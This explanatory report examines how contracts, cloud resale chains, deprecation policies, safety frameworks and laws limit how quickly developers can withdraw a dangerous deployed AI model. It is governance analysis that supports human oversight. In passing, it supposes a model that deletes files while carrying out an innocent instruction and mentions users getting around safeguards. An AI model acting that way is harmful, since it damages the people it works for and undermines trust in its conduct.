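# How contracts, cloud distribution and deprecation policies limit the withdrawal of AI models

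## What pulling an AI model involves and what can slow it down

Companies that develop large language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access to them to other businesses, which build them into products such as coding tools, customer-service desks and programs that summarise medical notes. One model may be used in thousands of products whose makers the developer has never dealt with. Sometimes the developer learns only after release that the model is unsafe to keep running, for example because testers missed a dangerous ability or users found a way around the safeguards. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling such incidents, argues that testing before release is unlikely to catch every catastrophic risk, so developers should prepare to restrict or remove models already in use.

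To remove the model, the developer has to take it away from customers who hold contracts, cloud companies that resell it, governments, and people attached to it. How fast it can do that, and at what cost, depends largely on documents that lawyers and product managers wrote before anyone knew of the danger, and above all on whether the contracts let the developer withdraw a model at once for safety reasons.

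### The model and the software that calls it

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and the necessary computers can run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. A customer's software sends requests to an endpoint, the network address where those servers accept requests, and each request names the model to use.

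The name often refers to a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of the model. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025. Software can also use an alias, a general label that the developer points at one snapshot and may later point at another. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's running list of models it is shutting down, records that the alias `gpt-4-turbo-preview` pointed to the snapshot `gpt-4-0125-preview`. When a developer removes a snapshot, it can point the alias at a safer one so that software using the alias keeps working, with somewhat different answers, but requests that name the removed snapshot fail. Firms that test carefully have good reason to name the exact version they tested, so a withdrawal is more likely to stop their software suddenly.

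Contracts and switches matter only while the provider controls a model's weights. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can then use and modify these open-weight models without the developer's oversight or control. Nobody can recall the copies. Microsoft deleted its model WizardLM 2 in April 2024, a few hours after release, because its researchers had skipped a required test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and put it back online elsewhere. If someone stole the weights of a hosted model, the provider would be equally unable to recall them.

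When a hosted model becomes unavailable, the customer's software usually receives an error. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, recorded this on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic was cutting off its model Claude Fable 5 on the orders of the US government. His script sent the word "hi" to the model about once a minute. Attempt 36 received a greeting, but attempt 37 received error 404, the standard code for something a server cannot find. The error came with a message that Fable 5 was not available and advice to use Opus 4.8, but nothing switched the script to that model automatically.

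Customers can have requests switched to another model automatically if they set this up beforehand. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *Model Fallbacks* explains how a customer can list fallback models for the service to try in order when the preferred model is down, over its usage limit or refusing a request. These lists become outdated as models are withdrawn. The sample code names Claude Opus 4.1 as the fallback for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic shut down Opus 4.1 on its own platforms on 5 August 2026 and set 30 November as the last day for Sonnet 4.5. A firm that relied on those platforms and never revised the sample code would have had neither model available in December. Even a working fallback carries a risk, because it may behave differently on tasks for which nobody has tested it.

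### Six ways of losing a model

Suppose a firm sells hospitals a program for drafting discharge letters. The program sends its requests to one snapshot of a Claude model, and the firm buys that access from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, rather than from Anthropic. The firm could lose the snapshot in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | What the hospital software firm would notice |
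|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A temporary stop to a customer's access while the contract continues | Requests fail, but the firm is still a customer and access may return |
| Termination | The end of the contract itself | The firm loses everything it bought under that contract |
| Modification | A change to the service, or the removal of part of it, during the contract; the clause that allows it is a modification right | The snapshot disappears while other models keep working |
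| Deprecation | The announcement that a model will be shut down on a stated date | A warning arrives; the program still works |
| Retirement | The date after which requests to the model fail | The program returns errors unless the firm has moved to another model |
| Emergency withdrawal | Removing a model from all customers within hours or days because of a danger, without the usual notice period | The program returns errors before the firm has tested a replacement |

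Suspension, termination and modification are actions a provider takes under a contract with a customer, while deprecation, retirement and emergency withdrawal describe what happens to the model, whoever is using it. A single event can fit both categories. The removal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was an emergency withdrawal and also a suspension, since Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The distinction matters because a developer that has to act quickly needs a contract clause that covers its action, and a right to suspend one customer for breaking the rules may not allow it to switch off a model for thousands of customers who have followed them.

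A model is normally deprecated before it is retired, and the notice period is the minimum time a provider says it will leave between the two. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works, but requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI uses "shut down" or "sunset" where Anthropic uses "retired", and both use "legacy" for a model that no longer receives updates and may be deprecated later. OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

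O'Brien and colleagues listed milder steps that a developer can take before an emergency withdrawal: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, or forbidding high-stakes uses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise treats shutdown as a relatively extreme step that could badly disrupt the services that depend on a model, and calls for ways to limit that disruption. O'Brien and colleagues proposed keeping a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. But in one of their scenarios the developer rejects such a list, because attackers skilled enough to defeat the model's safeguards could also break into the exempt accounts. The hospital firm therefore cannot count on an exemption, and its case for one weakens as the danger grows.

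### Who can switch the model off

Between the developer and the hospital stand two other companies, and each party in the chain has made promises to the next.

Anthropic supplies the model to AWS, and the firm in the example uses it through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software for running the model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each geographic region. Developers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic cannot switch off the Bedrock copy on its own and has to ask AWS to do it. In June 2026, AWS posted a notice saying that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions (copied by the outage-tracking service IsDown, 2026).

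AWS, the next company in the distribution chain, can cut off the model for every Bedrock customer. Its reference page for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, lists a launch date of 9 June 2026, an end of life no sooner than 9 June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months, but AWS revoked access within days of the launch.

The software firm has made promises of its own to the hospital, perhaps that the letter-drafting feature will be available on working days and that the firm will announce changes in advance. It can turn the feature off or connect it to another model, but only for its own customers. If it hears of a retirement in time, it can warn them. Make, whose customers link applications into automated workflows, did this before Anthropic retired two models on 15 June 2026. Its notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, told customers that modules still using those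 models would fail and listed replacements. An emergency withdrawal leaves no time for such a notice, but the firm's promises to the hospital still apply.

The hospital, at the bottom, can tell its staff to stop using the program. It has no contract with Anthropic in this example, and it may not know which model drafts its letters.

A real chain can be longer. APIYI (2026), a reseller, told its customers on 13 June that it was pausing Fable 5 because AWS had paused it. Its customers saw a Bedrock error message that the software had used up its three attempts, with no mention of a government order or a safety problem.

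The chain can also be shorter, even with the same cloud company. AWS (2026) announced Fable 5 on both Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic counts Claude Platform on AWS among the platforms it operates itself. On such a developer-operated platform, the developer runs the model and can switch it off, even if a cloud company sells it. Bedrock is a partner-operated platform, where the cloud company runs the model and sets its own retirement dates. A hospital supplier has a good reason to prefer Bedrock, because its prompts contain patients' notes and Anthropic cannot see the prompts that customers send there. But the same separation prevents Anthropic from switching off the model on Bedrock.

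### What stands in the way

Three kinds of constraint can slow a removal, and they call for different remedies.

A legal constraint is a promise that a provider may have to pay for breaking. It seldom stops a provider from cutting access, because the provider can switch the model off first and argue about the contract afterwards. The contract determines who pays and how much. The amount depends on what the provider promised about notice and uptime, whether the customer had bought provisioned throughput (model capacity reserved and paid for over a fixed term), and whether a liability cap limits damages, often to the past year's fees. Whether a published date such as AWS's 9 June 2027 is a promise or only a plan depends on the other clauses around it. O'Brien and colleagues also warned that clauses requiring a minimum uptime or a quick repair could push a developer to put a dangerous model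 back into service too early. They advised writing exceptions into such clauses and telling customers in advance that a model may be restricted or removed. A developer's safety framework, the published policy that says which dangerous capabilities trigger which protective measures, may also commit it to act against a model that its contracts commit it to supply.

When a cloud company runs the servers, a contract can oblige it to act on a developer's request to withdraw a model, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended for partners that hold a model's weights, but the cloud company's engineers still have to do the work in every region. Any sensible plan has the developer call hospitals and emergency services first, but developers cannot see Bedrock's logs, so Anthropic would depend on AWS to identify and reach those customers. Intermediaries also make it harder to tell whether a removal is complete.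 After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their vendors could still route requests to a suspended model, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used.

Commercial and political pressures also affect whether a developer decides to pull a model. The developer loses revenue while the model is off and may permanently lose customers to less cautious competitors, since switching to a rival's model often takes only a small software change. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Fortune (2026) interviewed after the June withdrawal, thought that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. That is one analyst's guess about the effect of government orders, but a company considering a voluntary removal also risks losing revenue. Governments can press for or against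 removal. A ministry that relies on a model may fight to keep it, whereas in June 2026 the US government demanded a removal that Anthropic considered unjustified.

These pressures probably grow with a model's age. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days, had not been available long enough for many other products to depend on them. They worried that companies would be less willing to act once a model was deeply built into other firms' software. Fable 5 also lasted three days, but it had far more users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Few of them can have come to rely on it in that time. A hospital supplier would still have been testing it, and would find it much harder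 to give up a model that had been in its software for a year.

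## What safety frameworks and laws say about taking down a released model

To judge whether its contracts leave enough room to withdraw a model, a developer needs to know what it may have to do. Developers describe their plans for dangerous models in safety frameworks, and several governments have added legal duties. Most of these commitments and duties concern the decision to release a model, and few cover withdrawing one after release.

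### The advice of 2023

O'Brien and colleagues published their plan in September 2023, the same month Anthropic released its first safety framework. They divided the work of restricting or removing a model into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, adds that a developer needs continuous logging and thresholds for action. Without them, customers would still be using the model while staff argued about whether a danger was serious enough to act on.

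Besides the problems of customers' dependence and uptime clauses, O'Brien and colleagues foresaw that withdrawing a model could harm the company itself and that companies could struggle to coordinate. Shutting down one developer's model may make the public little safer if rivals' models have the same dangerous ability.

The advice to keep control over access, and to agree with customers in advance that a model may be removed, provides a fairly exact test for any set of terms. The terms should let the developer remove a model from every customer, including those who have broken no rule, if it judges the model dangerous. The developer should be able to do this without waiting for a notice period to end, and any cloud company that runs a copy should have to follow its decision.

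### Anthropic's lapsed promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written commitment that called for such terms. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, covered cases where a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could supply at once. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses, using a weaker model for one subject area or making its monitoring more sensitive. Among measures that were safe enough, it would pick those that changed the customer's experience least. If none reduced the risk adequately, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

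Anthropic expected to need this step rarely and set no specific deadline, promising only to act promptly. But it also promised to rehearse emergencies, including ones where it had to restrict access to a deployed model, and to document how its models would meet the stronger standard on a partner's servers, where the safeguards might differ from its own.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and it no longer includes the promises to de-deploy and to rehearse. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They could decide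 to withdraw a model. Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not require this analysis when Anthropic discovers a new danger in a model already on sale.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the overall danger depends on all developers, and if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The argument about competitors is strongest for that sort of pause. It also applies to some extent to withdrawing a released model, if rivals sell the same dangerous ability.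 It is much weaker when the danger is specific to one model, for instance because attackers have found a way around its safeguards, since removing that model removes the danger whatever rivals do.

Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations: when it has a clear lead over competitors, and when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its change log that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it.

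Whether the policy requires Anthropic to withdraw a model or only permits it to do so matters for contracts, because the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major ones, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Under version 2.2, an agreement that prevented Anthropic from removing a model from a partner's cloud would have conflicted with the promise to de-deploy. Under version 3.4, the officer could still object to such an agreement, but it would not break a specific promise.

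### OpenAI's unnamed reaction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

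The commitments for the period after release are looser. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a severe risk develops quickly, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, can fast-track the case while the group's chair arranges an "immediate reaction as needed" with the company's leadership. That reaction could be a withdrawal, but OpenAI does not set a time limit or mention withdrawal, contracts or cloud partners. The group also aims to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive steps possible, which favours filters and account bans over a shutdown. In the same version, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously.

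OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sets a far lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It describes an incident response plan and teams that "mitigate and contain incidents", but again does not mention withdrawal. For each model it approves, OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. Those conditions would make good triggers for a withdrawal, but if OpenAI loses confidence in its reasons, the framework's response is a new risk assessment and an updated report on the model.

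OpenAI has set a deadline for deciding whether to pause its own research after a security alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring its most capable models during training and testing. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping an internal experiment is easier than stopping a product, because no outside customer is relying on it. But the rule settles in advance who must act and what happens if they remain unsure, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable for a model that customers are using.

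### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind will revise it if monitoring after release shows the need. The framework does not mention withdrawing a model or set a deadline for doing so, and it does not discuss customers' contracts or outside hosts.

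Microsoft goes a little further in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), promising to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. A pause in deployment could cover a model already on sale, but Microsoft does not say so. Amazon, in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), promises not to deploy a model above its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Neither company sets a deadline for removing a released model.

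Microsoft and Amazon also host other developers' models, but their frameworks are of little help here because they cover the companies' own models. The hospital supplier that buys Claude through Bedrock cannot learn from Amazon's framework how quickly AWS would act if Anthropic reported a danger, or whether AWS would act on its own if Anthropic did not. Any such obligation has to come from Amazon's agreement with Anthropic.

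### A model stopped before release

The frameworks are better suited to stopping a launch, as OpenAI showed in September 2026. The company had concluded on 7 August that its coming Astra models might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI said that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

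On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal testing had shown that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

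The decision came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, so it was probably embarrassing, and the company gave up whatever the model would have earned. But OpenAI had not yet promised the model to any customer. It had no notice period to shorten and no reserved capacity to refund, and it did not need a cloud company to revoke access. If the same test results had arrived a month after release, OpenAI would have had the same reason to act, but it would also have had to deal with all of those obligations. Under its framework, it would have had only to review the safeguards and react as needed.

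The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer would withdraw a released model. A company that wants to avoid withdrawals has good reason to test early, but early testing will not catch every danger.

### The European power to order a recall

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, or to restrict its availability. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026.

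For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply of a product still in the supply chain, and recall as getting the product back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The definitions do not mention models. If they also apply to models, switching off a hosted model for its existing customers would count as a recall, and an order for withdrawal alone might leave those customers with access.

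Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process suits a disagreement that lasts for weeks or months. When a danger must be addressed within hours, the developer will usually know of it first and will have to act before the Commission does.

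The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains a more direct commitment. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory undertakes to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if it can no longer regard the model's systemic risks (roughly, those large enough to affect society as a whole) as acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks do not name this step.

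The Code is the closest thing to a common standard for withdrawal, and a developer could reasonably cite it when asking a cloud company for a matching clause. But the phrase "as necessary" lets the signatory decide the timing. The Code's fixed deadlines, which range from two to 15 days depending on the harm, are for reporting serious incidents, not withdrawal. The Code also supports a law about the European market, so a developer might satisfy it by cutting off European customers while the model stayed available elsewhere.

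### Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require a developer to withdraw a model and gives no state agency the power to order a recall.

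California's law can, however, give legal force to a developer's own promise. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general could then enforce a clear commitment to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave that commitment out of the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both handle California's requirements in documents separate from their voluntary policies, so either company could make a bolder promise in its voluntary policy with less legal risk. Customers and the public would also have less power to hold it to that promise.

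New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors may discover that a company has ignored its withdrawal procedure, but only if the company has put one in writing.

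None of these reporting and auditing duties requires a developer to switch a model off. The US government used export controls, not laws of this kind, to force the removal of Fable 5. A developer under a binding order can at least argue that the law excuses it from promises the order forced it to break. A developer that finds the danger itself and acts before any authority does cannot make that argument, so its right to withdraw the model depends on the terms its customers have accepted.

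## Suspension, modification and termination rights in developers' own terms

The hardest case for a developer's terms is a model that turns out to be dangerous when no customer has broken a rule and no law forbids the service. It might cause harm in ordinary use, for example by deleting files while carrying out an innocent instruction. Or it might behave well for honest customers but give attackers an ability that testers missed, such as breaking into protected computers. A developer could reasonably want to withdraw the model urgently in either case, but some clauses cover harm from a customer's own use and not danger from attackers.

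Businesses that buy directly from a developer accept its standard terms unless they negotiate their own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025, according to *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI published one edition of its Services Agreement in May 2025, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a later one that took effect on 1 January 2026. Customers of the Gemini API, Google's direct service for software developers, accept both Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective 23 March 2026, and its general API terms. Google (2021) last revised those general terms two years before it launched Gemini.

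| | Anthropic, Commercial Terms | OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025 edition) | Google, Gemini API terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Risk to or attack on the services; customer's violation; legal prohibition; material increase in cost; cut-off by a vendor; unpaid fees | Legal requirement; customer's violation; "Security Emergency"; unpaid fees | Reasonable belief that the customer is violating the terms |
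| Right to change or remove features | No clause | OpenAI may update the services; a customer who loses material functionality may leave | Google may discontinue any part for any reason |
| Provider's right to end the contract | Any reason, with 30 days' notice; immediately if the law prohibits the service | Breach not cured within 30 days; insolvency; some copyright and patent disputes | Any reason, at any time |
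| Refund when access ends | No clause | Only in the copyright and patent disputes | No clause |
| Liability for cutting access | None for a suspension | No special exemption; the general limits on damages apply | None |

Anthropic and Google can end a contract without giving a reason, while OpenAI cannot. But termination is a poor way to remove a single model, because Anthropic would have to wait 30 days and the customer would lose every other Claude model too, including the ones it might switch to.

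### Anthropic's "Service Suspension" clause

Under this clause, Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all of the Services" if one of the listed grounds applies, so it can suspend access to one model and leave the others available.

Most of the grounds do not cover the hard case. A violation of the law, the usage policy or the other limits on use justifies action only against the customer responsible. Legal prohibition would cover a government order such as the one in June 2026, but not a danger that Anthropic discovers itself. Anthropic may also suspend access when a vendor cuts off something it needs to serve its customers, such as rented cloud servers, but it cannot use this ground until the vendor acts.

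Anthropic would have a better case under the ground of "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". If attackers were using a new trick to get past the model's safeguards, Anthropic could call that an attack on the service. But if the model turned out to know too much about making pathogens, the risk would be to the public rather than the service. A customer could fairly argue that the clause protects Anthropic's systems and that the drafters would have mentioned harm to other people if they had meant to include it. Anthropic could answer that operating a dangerous model exposes the whole service to lawsuits and government action, but that is a strained, though possible, reading of the clause.

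Anthropic has a clearer right to suspend a model that has become expensive than one that has become dangerous. It may suspend access if providing the service would materially increase its costs. If a model were safe only when trained staff reviewed thousands of suspicious requests a day, Anthropic could suspend it because of the expense. This argument fails if no safeguard would work at any price, which is when a withdrawal matters most.

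Some surrounding terms make a broad reading easier to defend. Anthropic only has to "reasonably believe" that a ground exists, so an honest mistake about the danger would not necessarily put it in breach. Courts often interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but the contract excludes that rule by treating neither party as the drafter. Disputes over damages go to a single arbitrator, whose ruling might never become public, so other customers may not learn how far the clause extends.

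Anthropic does not have to give advance notice of a suspension, but it must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the cause is cured, "where curable". If the danger lies in the model's weights and nobody can remove it, the suspension could last indefinitely. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses, although the customer may end the contract at any time by giving notice.

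The Commercial Terms contain no modification right, yet Anthropic regularly retires models. It has a good argument that it needs no such right, even to remove a dangerous model, because it never promised to keep any particular one. The contract permits the customer to use "the Services", which means Anthropic's offerings in general, and Anthropic supplies them "as available" without guaranteeing uninterrupted use. The contract incorporates the usage policy and the price page, but not the page where Anthropic announces deprecations. This argument is stronger than a strained reading of "risk", but it would not help against a customer whose negotiated contract promises a particular model.

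The suspension clause has hardly changed since Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) took effect in January of that year. The current terms date from a month after Anthropic's promise to de-deploy dangerous models took effect, but they do not mention that promise. The company also did not add a matching ground for suspension, perhaps because its lawyers thought the existing rights were sufficient.

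### What OpenAI's customers can do in five business days

Under Section 2.3 of OpenAI's Services Agreement, OpenAI may update its services "periodically" without needing a particular reason. If an update materially reduces functionality, OpenAI must email the customer, but the section does not require it to do so before the change. The customer has five business days from receiving the email to decide whether to end the contract, which takes 30 days' written notice.

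The customer has no other remedy under this section, so it cannot block the change, demand the old model back or ask for more time. A customer who loses a beta feature does not get the right to leave. The five-day limit was still in the current edition when ConductAtlas captured it in August 2026.

Suppose OpenAI removed a model and emailed a customer on Monday 4 January 2027. Software that depended on the model would fail that day. The customer would have until Monday 11 January to give notice of termination, and if it gave notice that day, the contract would end on 10 February. A firm that supplies hospitals could hardly test a replacement in five working days, so it would have to decide whether to leave before it knew whether another OpenAI model could replace the old one.

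Leaving may also be expensive. Under the May 2025 edition, fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and section 2.3 provides no refund. If a customer has committed to a minimum spend, any unpaid balance becomes due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer terminates "for cause", which the agreement does not define. If the firm had committed to $600,000 and paid $200,000, OpenAI could claim the other $400,000. The firm would argue that losing its model was good cause. OpenAI could reply that "for cause" refers to a breach of contract and that section 2.3 allowed the update.

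OpenAI can probably use section 2.3 to withdraw a dangerous model at once, because the section does not limit the reasons for an update and expressly anticipates a material loss of functionality. This reading depends on removal counting as an update, though the word usually suggests a newer version and the section does not mention discontinuing anything. A customer could also point to OpenAI's warranty that its services will match its documentation. But the company's list of deprecations is arguably part of that documentation, and the list allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns.

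OpenAI's right to suspend customers is less useful here. It covers legal requirements, violations, unpaid fees and a "Security Emergency", which the agreement defines as use by a customer or its end users that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement or liability. The customer need not have done anything wrong. If a model might delete files during any ordinary task, every customer's use could qualify. But if a model is dangerous only when attackers use it, a firm using it to draft discharge letters does not create that risk, and the definition does not clearly cover the firm's use.

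Other details suggest that OpenAI wrote the clause for misused accounts, not faulty models. Suspension must be "necessary" to prevent or end the emergency, a stricter test than the reasonable belief that Anthropic needs. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and to help restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, which a customer cannot do if the problem is in the model itself.

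OpenAI's archived *Business Terms*, dated November 2023, allowed it to suspend access or end the contract to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to the company, its services or any third party, even if the risk did not come from the customer's use. OpenAI only had to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer and offer a chance to resolve the issue first. The newer agreement keeps the phrase "credible risk of harm" but limits it to risks from the customer's use. This change probably made the contract more attractive to businesses that feared losing access through no fault of their own, but it also removed OpenAI's clearest contractual basis for an emergency withdrawal.

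The Services Agreement has a procedure for withdrawing a service over intellectual property. If OpenAI reasonably believes that someone is likely to bring an infringement claim, it must replace the service, modify it, or obtain the right to continue it. If none of these is commercially practicable, it may end the contract and refund prepaid amounts for unused services. The agreement has no equivalent procedure for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

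OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, allow OpenAI to remove any GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built, at any time, for any reason and without notice. They do not give OpenAI the same right over its own models. Because these terms override the main agreement if the two conflict, OpenAI could add such a right to them without rewriting the rest of its contract.

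### Google's right to discontinue any API

Google reserves a right to discontinue its APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), or any portion or feature of them, "for any reason and at any time without liability". The Gemini terms apply these rules to the Gemini API. A single model would naturally count as a portion or feature of that service, so Google could withdraw a dangerous model at once, whether it threatened ordinary users or mainly helped attackers.

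Google's right to discontinue also applies to paying customers of the Gemini API. Parts of the Google Cloud contract apply to paid use, but they cover only payment, governing law and a few related matters. Google's general API terms include any terms in an API's documentation, so a customer might argue that a published shutdown date is a contractual promise. California law also implies a duty of good faith in contracts, which could matter if Google used a safety concern as a pretext for removing an unprofitable model, but a customer would have a weak case in a genuine emergency.

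Google gains a wide right to withdraw models partly by forbidding some critical uses, where a sudden shutdown would do the most harm. Customers may not use its APIs where their use or failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage, and they may not use the Gemini API in clinical practice. A supplier of hospital software might therefore have to buy Gemini through Google Cloud, under a different contract.

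Google Cloud has recently widened its suspension rights to cover customers whom it reasonably considers unlikely to pay, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas (2026) of a change detected on 3 September. The change is not aimed at dangerous models.

A developer can also gain flexibility by selling a model as a preview. OpenAI's agreement allows it to change beta services at any time without notice and excludes liability for them. This works best if customers treat previews as experiments, but some previews are in commercial use. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally restrict previews to testing, but lift that restriction for several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on the company's platform for building AI agents. Businesses can build products on these models, and a sudden withdrawal would be just as disruptive for them despite the preview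 label.

### Terms for individual users

Individuals usually have less protection than businesses. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October, the company may modify, suspend or discontinue its services "in whole or in part, at any time without notice", though it says it will try to give reasonable notice except in urgent situations such as abuse, legal demands or security problems. It also disclaims liability for such changes and warns subscribers that particular features may not always be available.

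Anthropic's terms give it a clearer right to remove a model from someone who uses it at home than from a company that has built it into a product. Consumer law may limit how much of a subscription fee Anthropic can keep, but that affects the cost of the withdrawal more than its speed.

OpenAI's terms for individuals also let the company suspend or terminate access, but the ground ConductAtlas quotes is that the user's own use could cause risk or harm. As with OpenAI's business agreement, it is therefore unclear whether that ground applies when the danger comes from attackers rather than the user.

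### The hard case under each contract

| Contract | Clause that clearly covers it | Clause that could be stretched to cover it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Commercial Terms | None | Risk to the services; material increase in cost | Whether "risk" includes danger to the public; there is no clause on removing a model |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | None | Updates that reduce functionality, probably; "Security Emergency" if ordinary use could cause harm | Whether removing a model is an update; whether a customer who leaves still owes its minimum commitment |
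| OpenAI, Business Terms of 2023, since replaced | Suspension or termination to prevent a credible risk of harm | Not needed | How much time the customer would have to resolve the issue |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Right to discontinue any part for any reason | Not needed | Whether dates in the documentation are binding |
| Anthropic, Consumer Terms | Right to modify, suspend or discontinue at any time | Not needed | What consumer law requires Anthropic to refund |

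None of these contracts lists danger as a reason for withdrawing a model, though OpenAI's older terms came closest. Google's API terms and Anthropic's consumer terms allow the withdrawal of a dangerous model because they reserve an almost unlimited right to stop the service. Under the current business terms, Anthropic's best argument is that it never promised a particular model, and OpenAI's is that it may reduce functionality through an update. Both arguments would probably succeed against a customer on the public terms, but a customer can weaken either by negotiating. An express right to remove a model the developer reasonably considers dangerous would be more secure.

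### How negotiated agreements narrow the public terms

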